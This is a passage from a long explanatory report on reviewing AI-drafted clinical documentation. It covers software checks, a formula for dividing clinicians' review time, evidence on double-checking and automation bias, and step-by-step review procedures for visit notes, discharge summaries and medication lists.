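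Neither version detects an omission from one section if the note states the fact elsewhere. If the ibuprofen reaction is missing from the allergy list but appears in the history, the software finds it there and passes the note. In 55 of 61 such pairs, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but haven't tested this.

The version with separate steps is also poor at finding additions, because an invented finding doesn't remove anything from the list of facts. A hospital that used it would need an ordinary judge as well.

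### From test notes to real ones

Fox and colleagues also ran both versions on 261 notes from the scribe audit. The strict panel had upheld an omission in 87 of these and no errors in the other 174. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with an upheld omission and 22.4% of those with no upheld errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

Both rates rose because real notes leave out more than the test notes did. Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions, since the panel's standard was so strict. Flagging only scores below 8 lowered the single prompt's detection rate to 32.2% and its false alarm rate to 5.2%. At the original threshold, its false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a clinic would have to set the threshold using its own notes.

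Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 150 have an omission, close to the 15.4% in the audit. At the test rates, the separate steps would flag about 37 of those 150 (150 × 0.246) and about 23 of the 850 complete notes (850 × 0.027).

| Per 1,000 notes | Separate steps, test rates | Single prompt, test rates | Separate steps, real-note rates | Single prompt, real-note rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
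| True catches | 37 | 55 | 78 | 128 |
| False alarms | 23 | 53 | 190 | 376 |
| Total flags | 60 | 108 | 268 | 504 |
| Omissions missed | 113 | 95 | 72 | 22 |
| Unflagged notes with an omission | 12.0% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 4.4% |

In the first column, 62% of flags are real, so they are worth a clinician's time. But a clean result means little, because a note that passes still has a 12% chance of an omission, compared with 15% before the check. The last column looks much safer, but the clinician would have to recheck half of all notes.

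### Why a person should handle the flags

Software could also correct the errors it finds, but a study of a different task suggests this is risky. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a system that answers questions, checks each claim against the guidelines and rewrites any claim that fails. Only 45% to 51% of the claims it flagged were real errors, depending on how it searched the guidelines. The rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors left in the final answers. In a patient's note, such a rewrite could replace a correct dose with a wrong one before any clinician saw the note.

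A second model may be more useful for deciding which claims a person should check. An expert found errors in 3 of 11 claims that the system had accepted but a second model disputed, compared with 2 of 89 that both had accepted, though these numbers are small.

### What clinicians do after a clean result

None of these studies measured whether clinicians check less carefully when software finds nothing. The breast-screening experiment gives some reason to worry that they do, because readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% for cancers that the AI had not marked.

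The effect of a similar fall in reviewers' catch rate depends on how careful they were to begin with. The table uses the same 150 omissions and assumes that clinicians correct all 37 that the software would flag at the test rates. The last column reduces clinicians' catch rate on unflagged notes by the same proportion as in the breast-screening experiment.

| Clinicians' catch rate without software | Caught without software | Caught with software, same care | Caught with software, less care |
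|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 71 | 56 |
| 60% | 90 | 105 | 74 |

Even if the software makes them less careful, clinicians who catch 30% of omissions without it catch more with it. Those who already catch 60% end up catching fewer, because they miss more additional omissions among the 113 unflagged ones than they gain among the 37 flagged ones. The software is therefore most likely to do harm where review already works well.

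When an automated check finds no errors, the wording of the result might affect how carefully clinicians review the draft, though nobody seems to have tested this for clinical notes. "Note verified" suggests that nothing is left to check. "Doses and identity match the record; omissions not checked" is more accurate and reminds the clinician to think about what the patient said.

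## How to calculate where review time prevents most harm

Clinicians and software both miss some errors, so an organisation has to decide which errors to spend its limited review time on. A short formula can help. It is a planning aid, not an established clinical standard, and nobody seems to have tested whether patients are safer when clinicians follow it. Its main value is that an organisation has to write down its assumptions to use it, and can then see which of them change the answer.

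### The formula

Each check, such as comparing doses with the source, needs four numbers:

- **r** is the average number of errors of that kind in a document before review.
- **h** is the harm one of those errors would do if nobody caught it, on a scale where 10 is twice as bad as 5.
- **k** is how quickly a reviewer finds them.
- **t** is the number of minutes the reviewer spends on the check.

The expected harm left after review is the sum of r × h × exp(−kt) over all the checks, where exp(−kt) is the share of errors still in the document after t minutes. When k is 1.5, 22% of the errors remain after one minute and 5% after two, so a reviewer finds far fewer errors in the second minute than in the first.

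More time on a check reduces harm at a rate of r × h × k × exp(−kt) per minute. If that rate is higher for doses than for omissions, the reviewer should move a few seconds from omissions to doses. The best split equalises the rate across all the checks that receive time. A check gets no time if its rate is below this shared rate even at the start.

The same calculation comes from search theory, which US Navy researchers developed during the Second World War to decide where to look for submarines. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) noted that the exponential detection curve was fairly realistic for many military searches but had "definite drawbacks" in others, and solved the problem for curves of other shapes.

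### A two-minute review

Suppose a clinician has two minutes for each draft and three checks to make. The numbers in this example are invented, and an organisation would replace them with error rates from its own drafts and catch rates from its own reviewers.

| Check | r | h | k | Harm without review (r × h) | Starting rate (r × h × k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication and allergy | 0.08 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
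| Omissions | 0.15 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Wording and dates | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Medication has the highest starting rate, so it gets the first seconds. Its rate falls as the reviewer finds errors, and once it has dropped to 0.24, omissions should get some time too. From then on, the two rates should stay equal:

1.2 × exp(−1.5 × medication minutes) = 0.24 × exp(−0.4 × omission minutes)

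Taking logarithms and using the two-minute total gives 1.9 × medication minutes = 2.41, so the clinician should spend about 1.27 minutes on medication and 0.73 on omissions. Both rates are then 0.18, still above the 0.10 for wording and dates, so wording and dates get no time.

This split leaves harm of 0.62, compared with 0.77 if the clinician gives each check 40 seconds and 1.45 with no review. Omissions account for 0.45 of the 0.62, because the clinician can find only a quarter of them in 44 seconds.

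With more checks, a spreadsheet is easier than algebra. It can split the two minutes into five-second blocks and assign each block in turn to the check with the highest current rate.

### A faster way to find omissions

Now suppose the reviewer gets a list of the important facts from the source, and this raises k for omissions from 0.4 to 1.2.

| Method and split | Medication | Omissions | Wording and dates | Remaining harm |
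|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list, equal thirds | 0.67 min | 0.67 min | 0.67 min | 0.77 |
| No list, best split | 1.27 min | 0.73 min | 0 | 0.62 |
| Fact list, equal thirds | 0.67 min | 0.67 min | 0.67 min | 0.58 |
| Fact list, best split | 1.08 min | 0.92 min | 0 | 0.41 |

Improving how clinicians check drafts can prevent more harm than improving how they divide their time. Here, a clinician who has the list and divides the time equally does slightly better than one who divides it perfectly without the list. Reducing the remaining harm to 0.41 without the list would take about three and a half minutes per draft, which adds 38 minutes a day for a GP with 26 daily notes.

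Tripling k is probably optimistic. *CARE* (2026) describes software that marks possible omissions and hallucinations in AI-written medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with no increase in review time, but the share clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%. Under the formula, the larger gain would multiply k by about 2.2, leaving harm of 0.47 in the two-minute example. The smaller would multiply k by about 1.3, leaving harm of 0.58.

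Halving the number of omissions in the drafts would cut the remaining harm to 0.39, even if clinicians reviewed them the same way. *FactsR* (2025) describes software that extracts and refines facts during the consultation, with the clinician involved, before it writes the note. In the developers' evaluation, these notes were more complete than those from conventional scribe methods.

### Disputed harm weights

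Rating a medication error as 2.5 times as bad as an omission is a judgment, and clinicians will disagree about it. The table shows how the best split of review time changes with the harm weight for omissions. The last column gives the harm that remains if the clinician keeps the original split of 1.27 and 0.73 minutes.

| Harm weight for an omission | Medication | Omissions | Wording and dates | Remaining harm, best split | Remaining harm, original split |
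|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 min | 0 | 0.15 min | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.27 min | 0.73 min | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.90 min | 1.10 min | 0 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

Doubling the weight from 4 to 8 gives omissions more time than medication, but a clinician who kept the original split would leave only 3% more harm, so choosing between 4 and 8 isn't worth many meetings. But if a committee chose 1 when the right weight was 8, clinicians would stop looking for omissions altogether and leave 25% more harm than necessary.

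Raters can disagree by that much. In *Targeting antimicrobial restriction*, seven experts rated the clinical significance of 30 interventions by hospital pharmacists and reached only "slight agreement". Training can help. The pharmacists in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* practised on the same patient records and discussed their differences before rating prescribing errors. Their lowest kappa for severity was 0.76, which is good agreement. But raters can agree on a grade and still not know whether a grade 4 error is twice as harmful as a grade 2 error, and the formula depends on that ratio.

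The harm weight also has to describe the same errors as the error rate. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024) found in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* that one type of error was far more common in their radiotherapy clinic than national estimates suggested, because staff had recorded even trivial cases. A hospital would create a similar mismatch if it counted every missing detail as an omission but took its harm weight from missing allergies.

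### Uncertain catch rates

Organisations will usually know less about k than about r. k is −ln(1 − catch rate) divided by the minutes spent on review, where the catch rate is the share of errors reviewers catch in that time. A 30% catch rate in one minute gives a k of 0.36 per minute. Published catch rates for AI-drafted records are few and vary widely, so an organisation needs to measure its own.

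Kim and colleagues estimate catch rates from two successive checks of the same work. In their clinic, the initial check of radiotherapy plans found eight dose calculation errors and a later check found two more. If both checks catch the same share of the errors that reach them, that share is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. The estimated total number of errors is 8² / (8 − 2), or about 11, so roughly one got past both checks. These numbers are so small that one more error found at the second check would have lowered the estimated catch rate to 62.5%.

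The same check can also catch one type of error much more reliably than another. In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022) used two years of incident reports from their radiotherapy department. The initial plan check caught 14 of 16 errors about which side of the body to treat, but only 10 of 32 incorrect field parameters. This supports using a separate k for each type of error. The true catch rates may be lower, since errors that nobody noticed produce no incident reports.

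Data checking in clinical trials closely resembles record review, because staff compare the trial's data with patients' original records. Sponsors have tried to save money by checking only the riskier data. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a scoping review, found no absolute measures of how accurate this checking is. It warns against reducing the checks without knowing how many critical errors they miss.

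The shape of the detection curve is uncertain as well. The formula assumes that a reviewer with enough time would find every error, but checking a draft against the chart never reveals an error in the chart itself, such as a stopped drug that is still listed. If detection of medication errors levels off at 70%, the best split of review time moves about 11 seconds from medication errors to omissions, and the remaining harm rises to 0.82.

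Some checks also take time to set up. If the reviewer needs half a minute to open the chart before finding any omissions, the best two-minute plan leaves out the check for omissions. The remaining harm is then 0.69, compared with 0.71 for the best plan that includes that check. A quick look for omissions could therefore waste time, so a discharge summary from a long stay may need a longer review or a fact list.

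### One reading for several checks

The formula counts each minute toward only one check. In practice, a reviewer who replays a conversation to look for omissions will also hear the doses. Suppose each minute spent on omissions reduces medication errors as much as 20 seconds of dedicated checking. The best split is then about 0.72 minutes for medication and 1.28 for omissions, nearly the reverse of the original split, and the remaining harm falls to 0.55.

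*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) examines a related choice in social science research that uses language models. In its model, a researcher divides attention between checking particular stages and overseeing the whole project. The best division depends partly on how productive each activity is, which an organisation could estimate for clinical drafts by timing reviewers and recording every type of error they find, including those they weren't looking for.

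### Documents with many errors

Errors also cluster in particular documents. In the 2026 scribe audit, fewer than a third of the notes had an upheld error, but one had 18. Spending more time on some documents may therefore be better than dividing the same two minutes more carefully within each one.

Suppose a fifth of the documents contain four-fifths of the errors, and staff can tell in advance which documents those are. If the average review time stays at two minutes, the formula gives each of these documents nearly eight minutes and each of the others about half a minute. The remaining harm falls from 0.62 to 0.30 per document. But if the chosen documents have no more errors than the rest, the same plan leaves 0.83, which is more than the 0.62 left when every document gets two minutes. Staff should therefore test whether they can identify the risky documents before they cut review of the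 others.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested ways to choose cases for human review when people could see only 5% to 50% of them. One method ranked cases by how much a reader's input was likely to improve the decision. In one set of conditions, it beat a ranking based on how close the model was to changing its decision. It usually matched or beat that ranking in a second set and had no consistent advantage in a third. Similarly, a drafted clinical note that the model is unsure about is worth sending to a clinician only if the clinician has something to check it against.

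### Failure mode analysis

Hospitals already have a method for ranking risks, called failure mode and effects analysis. A team maps a process and lists the ways it could fail. It scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, then multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number".

Failure mode analysis uses factors similar to h, r and k, but it gives higher priority to errors that are hard to detect, whereas the formula can give them less time. If k for omissions were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the formula would give them no time. This makes sense because priority numbers are used to rank problems to fix, while the formula is used to divide minutes among existing checks. For an error with a high priority number and a low k, a better detection method would help more than extra review time.

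The method has serious weaknesses. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with 22 reported incidents. The teams had not foreseen nine of the incidents, seven of which were omitted doses. A group that lists its checks from memory could similarly overlook omissions, which is another reason to start from a sample of real drafts.

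Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores. A severity of 3 with a frequency of 8 gives the same product as a severity of 8 with a frequency of 3, but a score of 8 doesn't mean a fixed number of times more harm than a score of 3.

Teams may also score the same failure differently. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.b*, which covers testing radiotherapy machines, cites a survey in which 184 medical physicists scored the same 11 failures and disagreed on the risk. The guideline recommends that each institution do its own analysis.

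There is little evidence that failure mode and effect analysis reduces errors. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) observe that studies of the method usually recommend actions but seldom report fewer failures afterwards. They describe eight analyses in a Finnish children's hospital, which identified 59 possible failures and led to 52 planned actions. Staff had proposed another 11 topics but dropped seven for lack of time.

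Language models can help add possible failures to the list. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four models to look for failures in a radiotherapy planning system and found 79 that earlier expert analyses had missed. A longer list is useful only if someone then measures how often the failures happen. There seems to be no published failure mode analysis of an ambient scribe.

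### Selective double-checking of medicines

Many hospitals allocate checking by risk, requiring a second nurse to check certain high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that two checks are better than one. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

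In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues for ending mandatory double-checks. Her team watched nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital that required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of them. The checks were independent in only 1% of cases, and in 93% the nurses shared information as they worked. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less severe errors. But errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it (29 per 100 doses, against 37), though those nurses may also have been more careful in other ways.

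In a randomised simulation by the same team, nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the planted errors, and independent pairs caught 77.7%. If the second check had been as good as the first and unrelated to it, pairs would have caught about 89%. Some of the shortfall probably came from reduced effort, since Westbrook reports that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when they worked in a pair. Only experienced nurses did better with an independent double-check than alone.

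Westbrook also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the unit saw no increase in reported errors, length of stay or deaths. Each second check takes about six to nine minutes, so ending unhelpful ones would free a lot of nursing time. A UK feasibility study registered with ISRCTN is preparing for a trial of safe single-checking in place of routine double-checks.

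*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives only weak support for checking everything. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-checks didn't report significantly more errors than units that checked all drugs. If selective checking caused the errors, no checking should have been at least as bad. Units that had more errors, or reported them more readily, may have introduced selective checking in response.

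Requiring a check also doesn't guarantee that people do it. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a signature for a check doesn't show that the nurse verified anything independently.

These studies suggest that a second signature on an AI draft will add little if the colleague signing has seen the first reviewer's conclusions. They are less informative about a single reviewer who must check particular fields, because nurses checking a syringe can see most of what they need, while a reviewer of a discharge summary may have to search the chart.

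### When to make a check mandatory

A formula that prioritizes easy corrections can leave a whole class of errors unchecked. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked AI answers by the chance of an error, how easily someone could fix it and its impact, divided by the cost of review. They tested the ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed.

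Ranking by risk alone found nearly as many wrong answers as the new ranking, but only about 43 of them could be corrected directly from the available evidence, compared with 102 under the new ranking. However, the new ranking selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim, and the errors it left unreviewed were worse when weighted by severity. The severity and ease-of-repair scores were assumptions, and no human reviewers took part, but clinical review could also leave serious errors unchecked if it favoured whatever was quickest to fix.

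A mandatory check makes sense when an error is rare, might be catastrophic and takes only seconds to look for. Suppose one draft in 2,000 contains another patient's details, and a ten-second comparison of names and dates of birth would catch 63% of these errors. With a harm weight of 50, the formula allocates no time to this check. Requiring it anyway would prevent 0.016 of harm but add 0.031 by taking ten seconds from the other checks. If the right weight is 500, the check would prevent 0.158, about five times the harm it adds. Because nobody can estimate such a weight precisely, it is reasonable to require the check, accepting a possible net increase in harm of 0.015 for a possible net reduction of 0.127.

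The same reasoning doesn't justify a long list of mandatory checks. Ten checks of ten seconds each would use 100 of the reviewer's 120 seconds and leave almost no time to look for omissions. An organisation should keep the list short, reserve it for errors that could cause severe harm, and use the formula to divide the remaining time.

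## A review procedure for each document and error type

Most of the review falls outside the few mandatory checks and still needs organising. The table lists the steps in order and shows what supports each one, because none of the studies described so far tested a complete procedure on AI-drafted records.

| Step | Who does it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the template so that fewer errors reach the draft | Whoever configures the software | Better instructions reduced omissions in one vendor's tests; the rest is inferred |
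| 2. Compare the draft with the record and flag mismatches | Software | Tested on planted errors, rarely with clinicians |
| 3. Recall what mattered before opening the draft | Signing clinician | Inferred |
| 4. Check a few named parts against the source | Signing clinician | Audits show where errors are common, not whether reviewers then catch more |
| 5. Read the whole draft once | Signing clinician | Inferred |
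| 6. Bring in a second person for some drafts | Pharmacist or colleague | Fewer medication errors in one non-randomised study, without AI |

### Keeping errors out of the draft

The software should copy the patient's name, sex and date of birth from the registration record, and the date of the visit from the appointment. The draft can keep the patient's own words for vaguer times. For example, "pain since yesterday" is accurate in a dated note, and nobody has to check a calculated date.

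If someone opens the wrong patient's record, all the details copied from it will be wrong but consistent with each other. O'Kane and colleagues recommend checking the patient's identifiers before pasting a note into the record, and this ten-second check should stay mandatory.

If the audio doesn't settle what belongs in a field, the draft should have "not stated" there. The scribes in the 2026 audit tended to fill in specific, made-up details instead.

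The template for a telephone appointment should replace the examination section with a heading such as "Reported by the patient". This gives the software somewhere to put the rashes patients describe and the blood pressures they read out. The template for a video call could have a section for what the clinician saw.

The template can also require an allergy status and any diagnosis the clinician stated. This is the best-supported change, because a similar revision more than halved major omissions in tests by Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues. But another change in those tests made the notes worse, so an organisation should try a new template on saved consultations first.

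### Who checks which error

Software should check any statement in the draft that has a matching field in the record. The signing clinician should check what only they know, such as whether they listened to the patient's chest. A second reviewer is worth the time mainly when they can consult a source the first reviewer didn't use.

| Document | Error class | Compare with | Who and when | On finding an error |
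|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Omission | Clinician's own list of what mattered; recording if in doubt | Signing clinician, before opening the draft | Add the fact where a reader will look for it |
| Visit note | Addition | What the clinician examined, advised and ordered | Signing clinician, soon after the visit | Delete it and anything that depends on it |
| Visit note | Wrong output | Prescriptions, allergy list and orders, then the conversation | Software, then signing clinician | Correct the note and any order based on it |
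| Visit note | Misplaced text | Section headings | Signing clinician, in the full read | Move it |
| Discharge summary | Omission | Drug chart, pending results, last senior review | Signing doctor, before reading the draft | Add the fact and the reason for it |
| Discharge summary | Addition | Bookings, referrals and the original notes | Ward clerk for bookings, signing doctor for the rest, before discharge | Delete it, or arrange it if the patient needs it |
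| Discharge summary | Wrong output | Latest note on the same problem | Signing doctor; for a long stay, also a colleague who knew the patient | Replace it with the final decision |
| Discharge summary | Misplaced text | Plan section | Signing doctor, in the full read | Move tasks for the GP into the plan |
| Medication list | Omission | Patient or carer, then a second source | Whoever takes the history, before the first drug orders | Add the drug and ask the prescriber about it |
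| Medication list | Addition, or a stopped drug | What the patient actually takes | Same person; pharmacist for long lists | Mark it as stopped, with the date, and tell the GP |
| Medication list | Wrong output | Package, prescription and patient | Software for doses; pharmacist for high-risk drugs | Correct the list and any order already written |
| Medication list | Misplaced text | Whether the drug is regular, as needed or a short course | Whoever takes the history | Move it to the right group |

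The last column matters because finding an error doesn't guarantee a better document. In *CARE*'s clinician study, flags brought more omissions to reviewers' attention, but in an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags.

Finding one error is also a reason to look for others, because the faulty notes in the scribe audit averaged about 1.5 distinct errors each. A sensible rule would be for a clinician who finds two serious errors to check the whole draft against its source or discard it.

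### Checking a visit note

Before opening the draft, the clinician spends about 20 seconds recalling why the patient came, anything that would change treatment, the diagnosis and what happens next, and jots down a few words. This comes first because reading a fluent draft makes it harder to remember what the draft left out.

Fox and colleagues showed that LLM judges also found more omissions when they listed the facts first, but a model with a transcript doesn't have to remember anything. Evidence from people is less encouraging. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which 48 physicians used a diagnostic system that became less reliable over time. Half of them made their own assessment before they saw the system's recommendation. When asked later about changes in the system, 8 of those 24 physicians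 said they had noticed the decline, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the recommendation first. Noticing a trend is a different task from finding a missing fact in one note, so recalling the facts first could still help, but that is a guess.

The clinician then opens the draft and checks four things:

1. **Medicines and allergies.** Does each drug and dose match what the patient and clinician said? Did anyone establish the allergy status?
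2. **Examination.** Did the clinician do everything listed here, and is an important finding missing because nobody said it aloud?
3. **Diagnosis.** If the clinician told the patient what was probably wrong, is that in the note, with the same degree of certainty?
4. **Plans recorded as done.** Has each test, referral or prescription really happened, or did the clinician only propose it?

Fox and colleagues recommend close reading of these four parts, and of the patient's identity when the record doesn't supply it. Of the 295 highly important errors that they could place in one of their 17 groups, 239 (81%) were in these five places. The list may catch a smaller share of errors in other products, because they chose the places after seeing these errors. It also misses some serious errors. In four consultations, for example, notes recorded that the patient had denied swelling or redness that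 the patient had reported or the clinician had found.

Reviewers can leave misplaced text until the full read. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians already move a lot of text between sections and correct names, doses and details of tests. We can't tell from these edits which problems they miss.

### A telephone note with four errors

In this invented example, a GP phones a 62-year-old woman who has had a cough for three weeks. She takes ramipril, which can cause a cough. The GP tells her this is the likely cause, replaces the ramipril with losartan 50 mg and says he will request a chest X-ray. He also asks whether she has coughed up blood, but he is reading an old test result and doesn't take in her answer. She says "mm-hm", and the speech recognition records "uh-uh".

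| In the draft | In the call | What finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Chest clear" | Nobody examined her | A template with no examination section, or the examination check |
| No diagnosis | The GP blamed the ramipril | Recall before reading |
| "Chest X-ray performed" | The GP planned to request one | Comparing the plan with the orders |
| "No blood coughed up" | She had coughed up blood | None of the steps |

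If the practice hasn't changed its template, the invented examination reaches the draft, and the GP deletes it as soon as he gets to that section. He also notices that the diagnosis is missing, because he wrote "ramipril cough, switched, X-ray" before opening the draft.

The software flags losartan because the patient's record still lists ramipril, a false alarm that the GP dismisses in a few seconds. When he looks for the X-ray among the orders, he finds he never requested it. He changes "performed" to "requested" in the note and sends the request, so this check corrects the patient's care as well as her note.

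The fourth error is the most serious, because coughing up blood can be a sign of lung cancer. The GP can't recall an answer he never took in. An LLM judge would pass the sentence because it matches the transcript, and reading the full document wouldn't help because the sentence looks normal. The recording would reveal the error, but the GP has no reason to play it. The X-ray may still lead to the right diagnosis, but only by luck.

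The GP's best chance to prevent this error was during the call. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that clinicians restate key details aloud to confirm them. If he had said "So, no blood at all?", the patient could have corrected him.

### Checking a discharge summary

The doctor who signs a discharge summary may not know the patient well enough to recall what mattered, so they should start with the chart. Four checks cover many of the serious errors in published drafts:

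- **Treatment courses.** For each drug that the team started, stopped or changed, the summary should give the reason and, for a temporary treatment, the end date.
- **Pending results.** Each test without a final result needs a named person or service to follow it up.
- **Follow-up.** Each appointment in the draft should match a booking or referral, and each booking should be in the draft.
- **Changes of plan.** The summary should match the latest senior decision on each main problem, and it shouldn't present a diagnosis as confirmed if the team only considered it or later ruled it out.

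AI drafts can easily leave out the reason for a treatment. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online post by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-generated discharge summary. The summary listed the new drugs, which the clinician could already see in the medication record, but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. Nor did it make clear whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. This is one anecdote, but the Stanford draft that left out why a patient was taking antibiotics had the same fault.

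Software can suggest possible omissions for reviewers to check. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that ranks ten possible omissions for each hospital course summary. Two clinicians reviewed its suggestions for 25 AI-written summaries. At least one of them judged 141 of the 250 suggestions (56.4%) to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28.4%). The corresponding figures for a method based on an LLM judge were 33.2% and 6.8%. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the tool's ten suggestions included at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed.

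A doctor could probably read ten suggestions in a minute or two, but the suggestions can't show that a summary is complete. Using a tool that aims to find nearly all omissions requires much more reading. With *CARE* set to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average, reviewers of one set of hospital courses would have to read about 71 source sentences per patient, or 62% of the chart text supplied. For a set of longer discharge records, they would have to read 236 sentences per patient.

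For a long stay under several teams, the signing doctor should also ask a colleague from an earlier team to read the part they know about, because they may remember decisions that nobody wrote down.

### Checking a medication list

Whoever takes the medication history should ask "What do you take?" before reading out the draft list, for the same reason that a clinician recalls a visit before opening the note. They can then ask whether the patient still takes each drug on the list, and ask about anything bought without a prescription.

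They also need a second source with a different origin, such as the medicine packages, a carer or a recent clinic letter. A GP record and a pharmacy record should count as one source. If the patient is too ill to answer, the list should be marked as unconfirmed until someone can ask them.

A pharmacist should check any medication list that is long or includes a high-risk drug, such as an anticoagulant, insulin or a strong opioid. Ten drugs is a reasonable initial cut-off for a long list because some small models began to drop entries at around that length, but no study has established that it is safe. A hospital with few pharmacists might have to set a higher cut-off.

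The pharmacist should make their own list before reading the first reviewer's conclusions. They should also be able to get the drug orders changed, which seemed to account for most of the difference in the children's hospital study.

### Whether directed review makes people miss other errors

A reviewer given four places to check may feel finished after checking them and miss errors elsewhere, as the breast-screening readers missed unmarked cancers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for marking uncertain passages in a model's output, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The method also gives its lowest uncertainty scores when a model repeats the same mistake confidently.

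The only direct evidence from medical summaries, the *CARE* study, is more reassuring. Flags covered 56.7% of omissions on average, and clinicians with flags found another 22.3% themselves, about half of the 43.3% left unflagged. Clinicians without flags found 50.4% of all omissions, so the flags don't seem to have made clinicians less careful with the rest. Clinicians with flags also corrected unflagged hallucinations about as often as flagged ones (58% against 51%).

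The 52% is approximate because these percentages are averages over reviews. The unflagged omissions may also have been easier to find than the others. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper and were taking part in an experiment about omissions, so a busy doctor might behave more like the breast-screening readers.

Professional translators also correct machine-written drafts. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators edited machine translations into Italian or Dutch, and most of them saw possible errors highlighted. Those with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the critical errors that the researchers had planted. But the Dutch translators made about a third fewer edits when they had highlights, and concentrated those edits on the highlighted text, while the Italian translators with highlights made more than twice as many edits as those without.

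Highlights didn't reliably save time either. Two-thirds of the translators who used them took longer on biomedical texts than they did without them, in some cases twice as long. Most didn't think the highlights had helped them find errors, although their results on the planted errors suggest the highlights did help.

Incorrect highlights may cause readers to take in less of a text. Researchers saw signs of this in a small test in *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), where they reversed the labels on 10 of 20 texts. The readers always did this test last, so tiredness may explain the result.

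Unlike highlights, a fixed list of places to check doesn't depend on software judging the draft correctly. But little evidence supports checklists in this setting. O'Kane and colleagues propose one for dental notes that covers tooth numbers, left and right, diagnosis, consent, medication, units and warnings to the patient, but they don't report testing it.

The best reply to the objection is to read the whole draft once after the directed checks, looking especially for contradictions, such as a drug that appears in the history but not in the medication list. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A full read won't catch an error that fits the rest of the note, but it takes only about a minute for a 250-word draft.

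### Links to the source

Links from a summary to the source notes can make the directed checks faster. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested them with 20 members of the public, who used AI summaries to answer questions about medical notes. When the summary contained a hallucination relevant to the question, participants answered correctly 12.5% of the time without links and 70% of the time with them. When experts had already verified the summary, the difference was smaller (75% without links and 90% with them) and not statistically significant.

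The questions directed readers to the faulty passages, so the test shows that links help people resolve a doubt, but not whether they help people notice an error. Experts judged 129 of 159 links to be completely correct.

In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), 46 clinicians and medical students could click on any sentence of a summary to see the matching sentence in the chart. They gave the tool an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but the researchers didn't measure whether it helped them find more errors. One of the researchers works for a company in this field. The software counted a sentence as verified if its wording was similar enough to a sentence in the chart, so a summary sentence that differed from the chart only in the dose could easily pass.

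*HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the facts behind a model's answers could also raise people's confidence in wrong answers. NYU Langone, the New York hospital group that added links to its hospital course summaries, plans a randomised trial of the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The trial will measure note quality and the time clinicians spend on notes.

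Until there are better results, reviewers should use links for particular statements that they doubt or that could cause harm.

### Comparison with a full review of every draft

The alternative is to give every sentence the same attention. The table compares the time this would take for a GP with 26 notes a day. The first two rows are assumptions.

| Type of review | Time per note | Time for 26 notes |
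|---|---|---|
| Directed checks only | 2 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Directed checks and one full read | 3 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| Average editing time in simulations | 4.5 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Expert check of every statement | 10 to 25 minutes | 4 to 11 hours |
| Replaying a 15-minute visit | 15 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes |

The third row comes from O'Kane and colleagues. The fourth comes from Kambhamettu and colleagues, whose experts checked summaries of about 150 words against notes of about 300 words. They also checked the links and suggested corrections, so checking the text alone would be somewhat faster.

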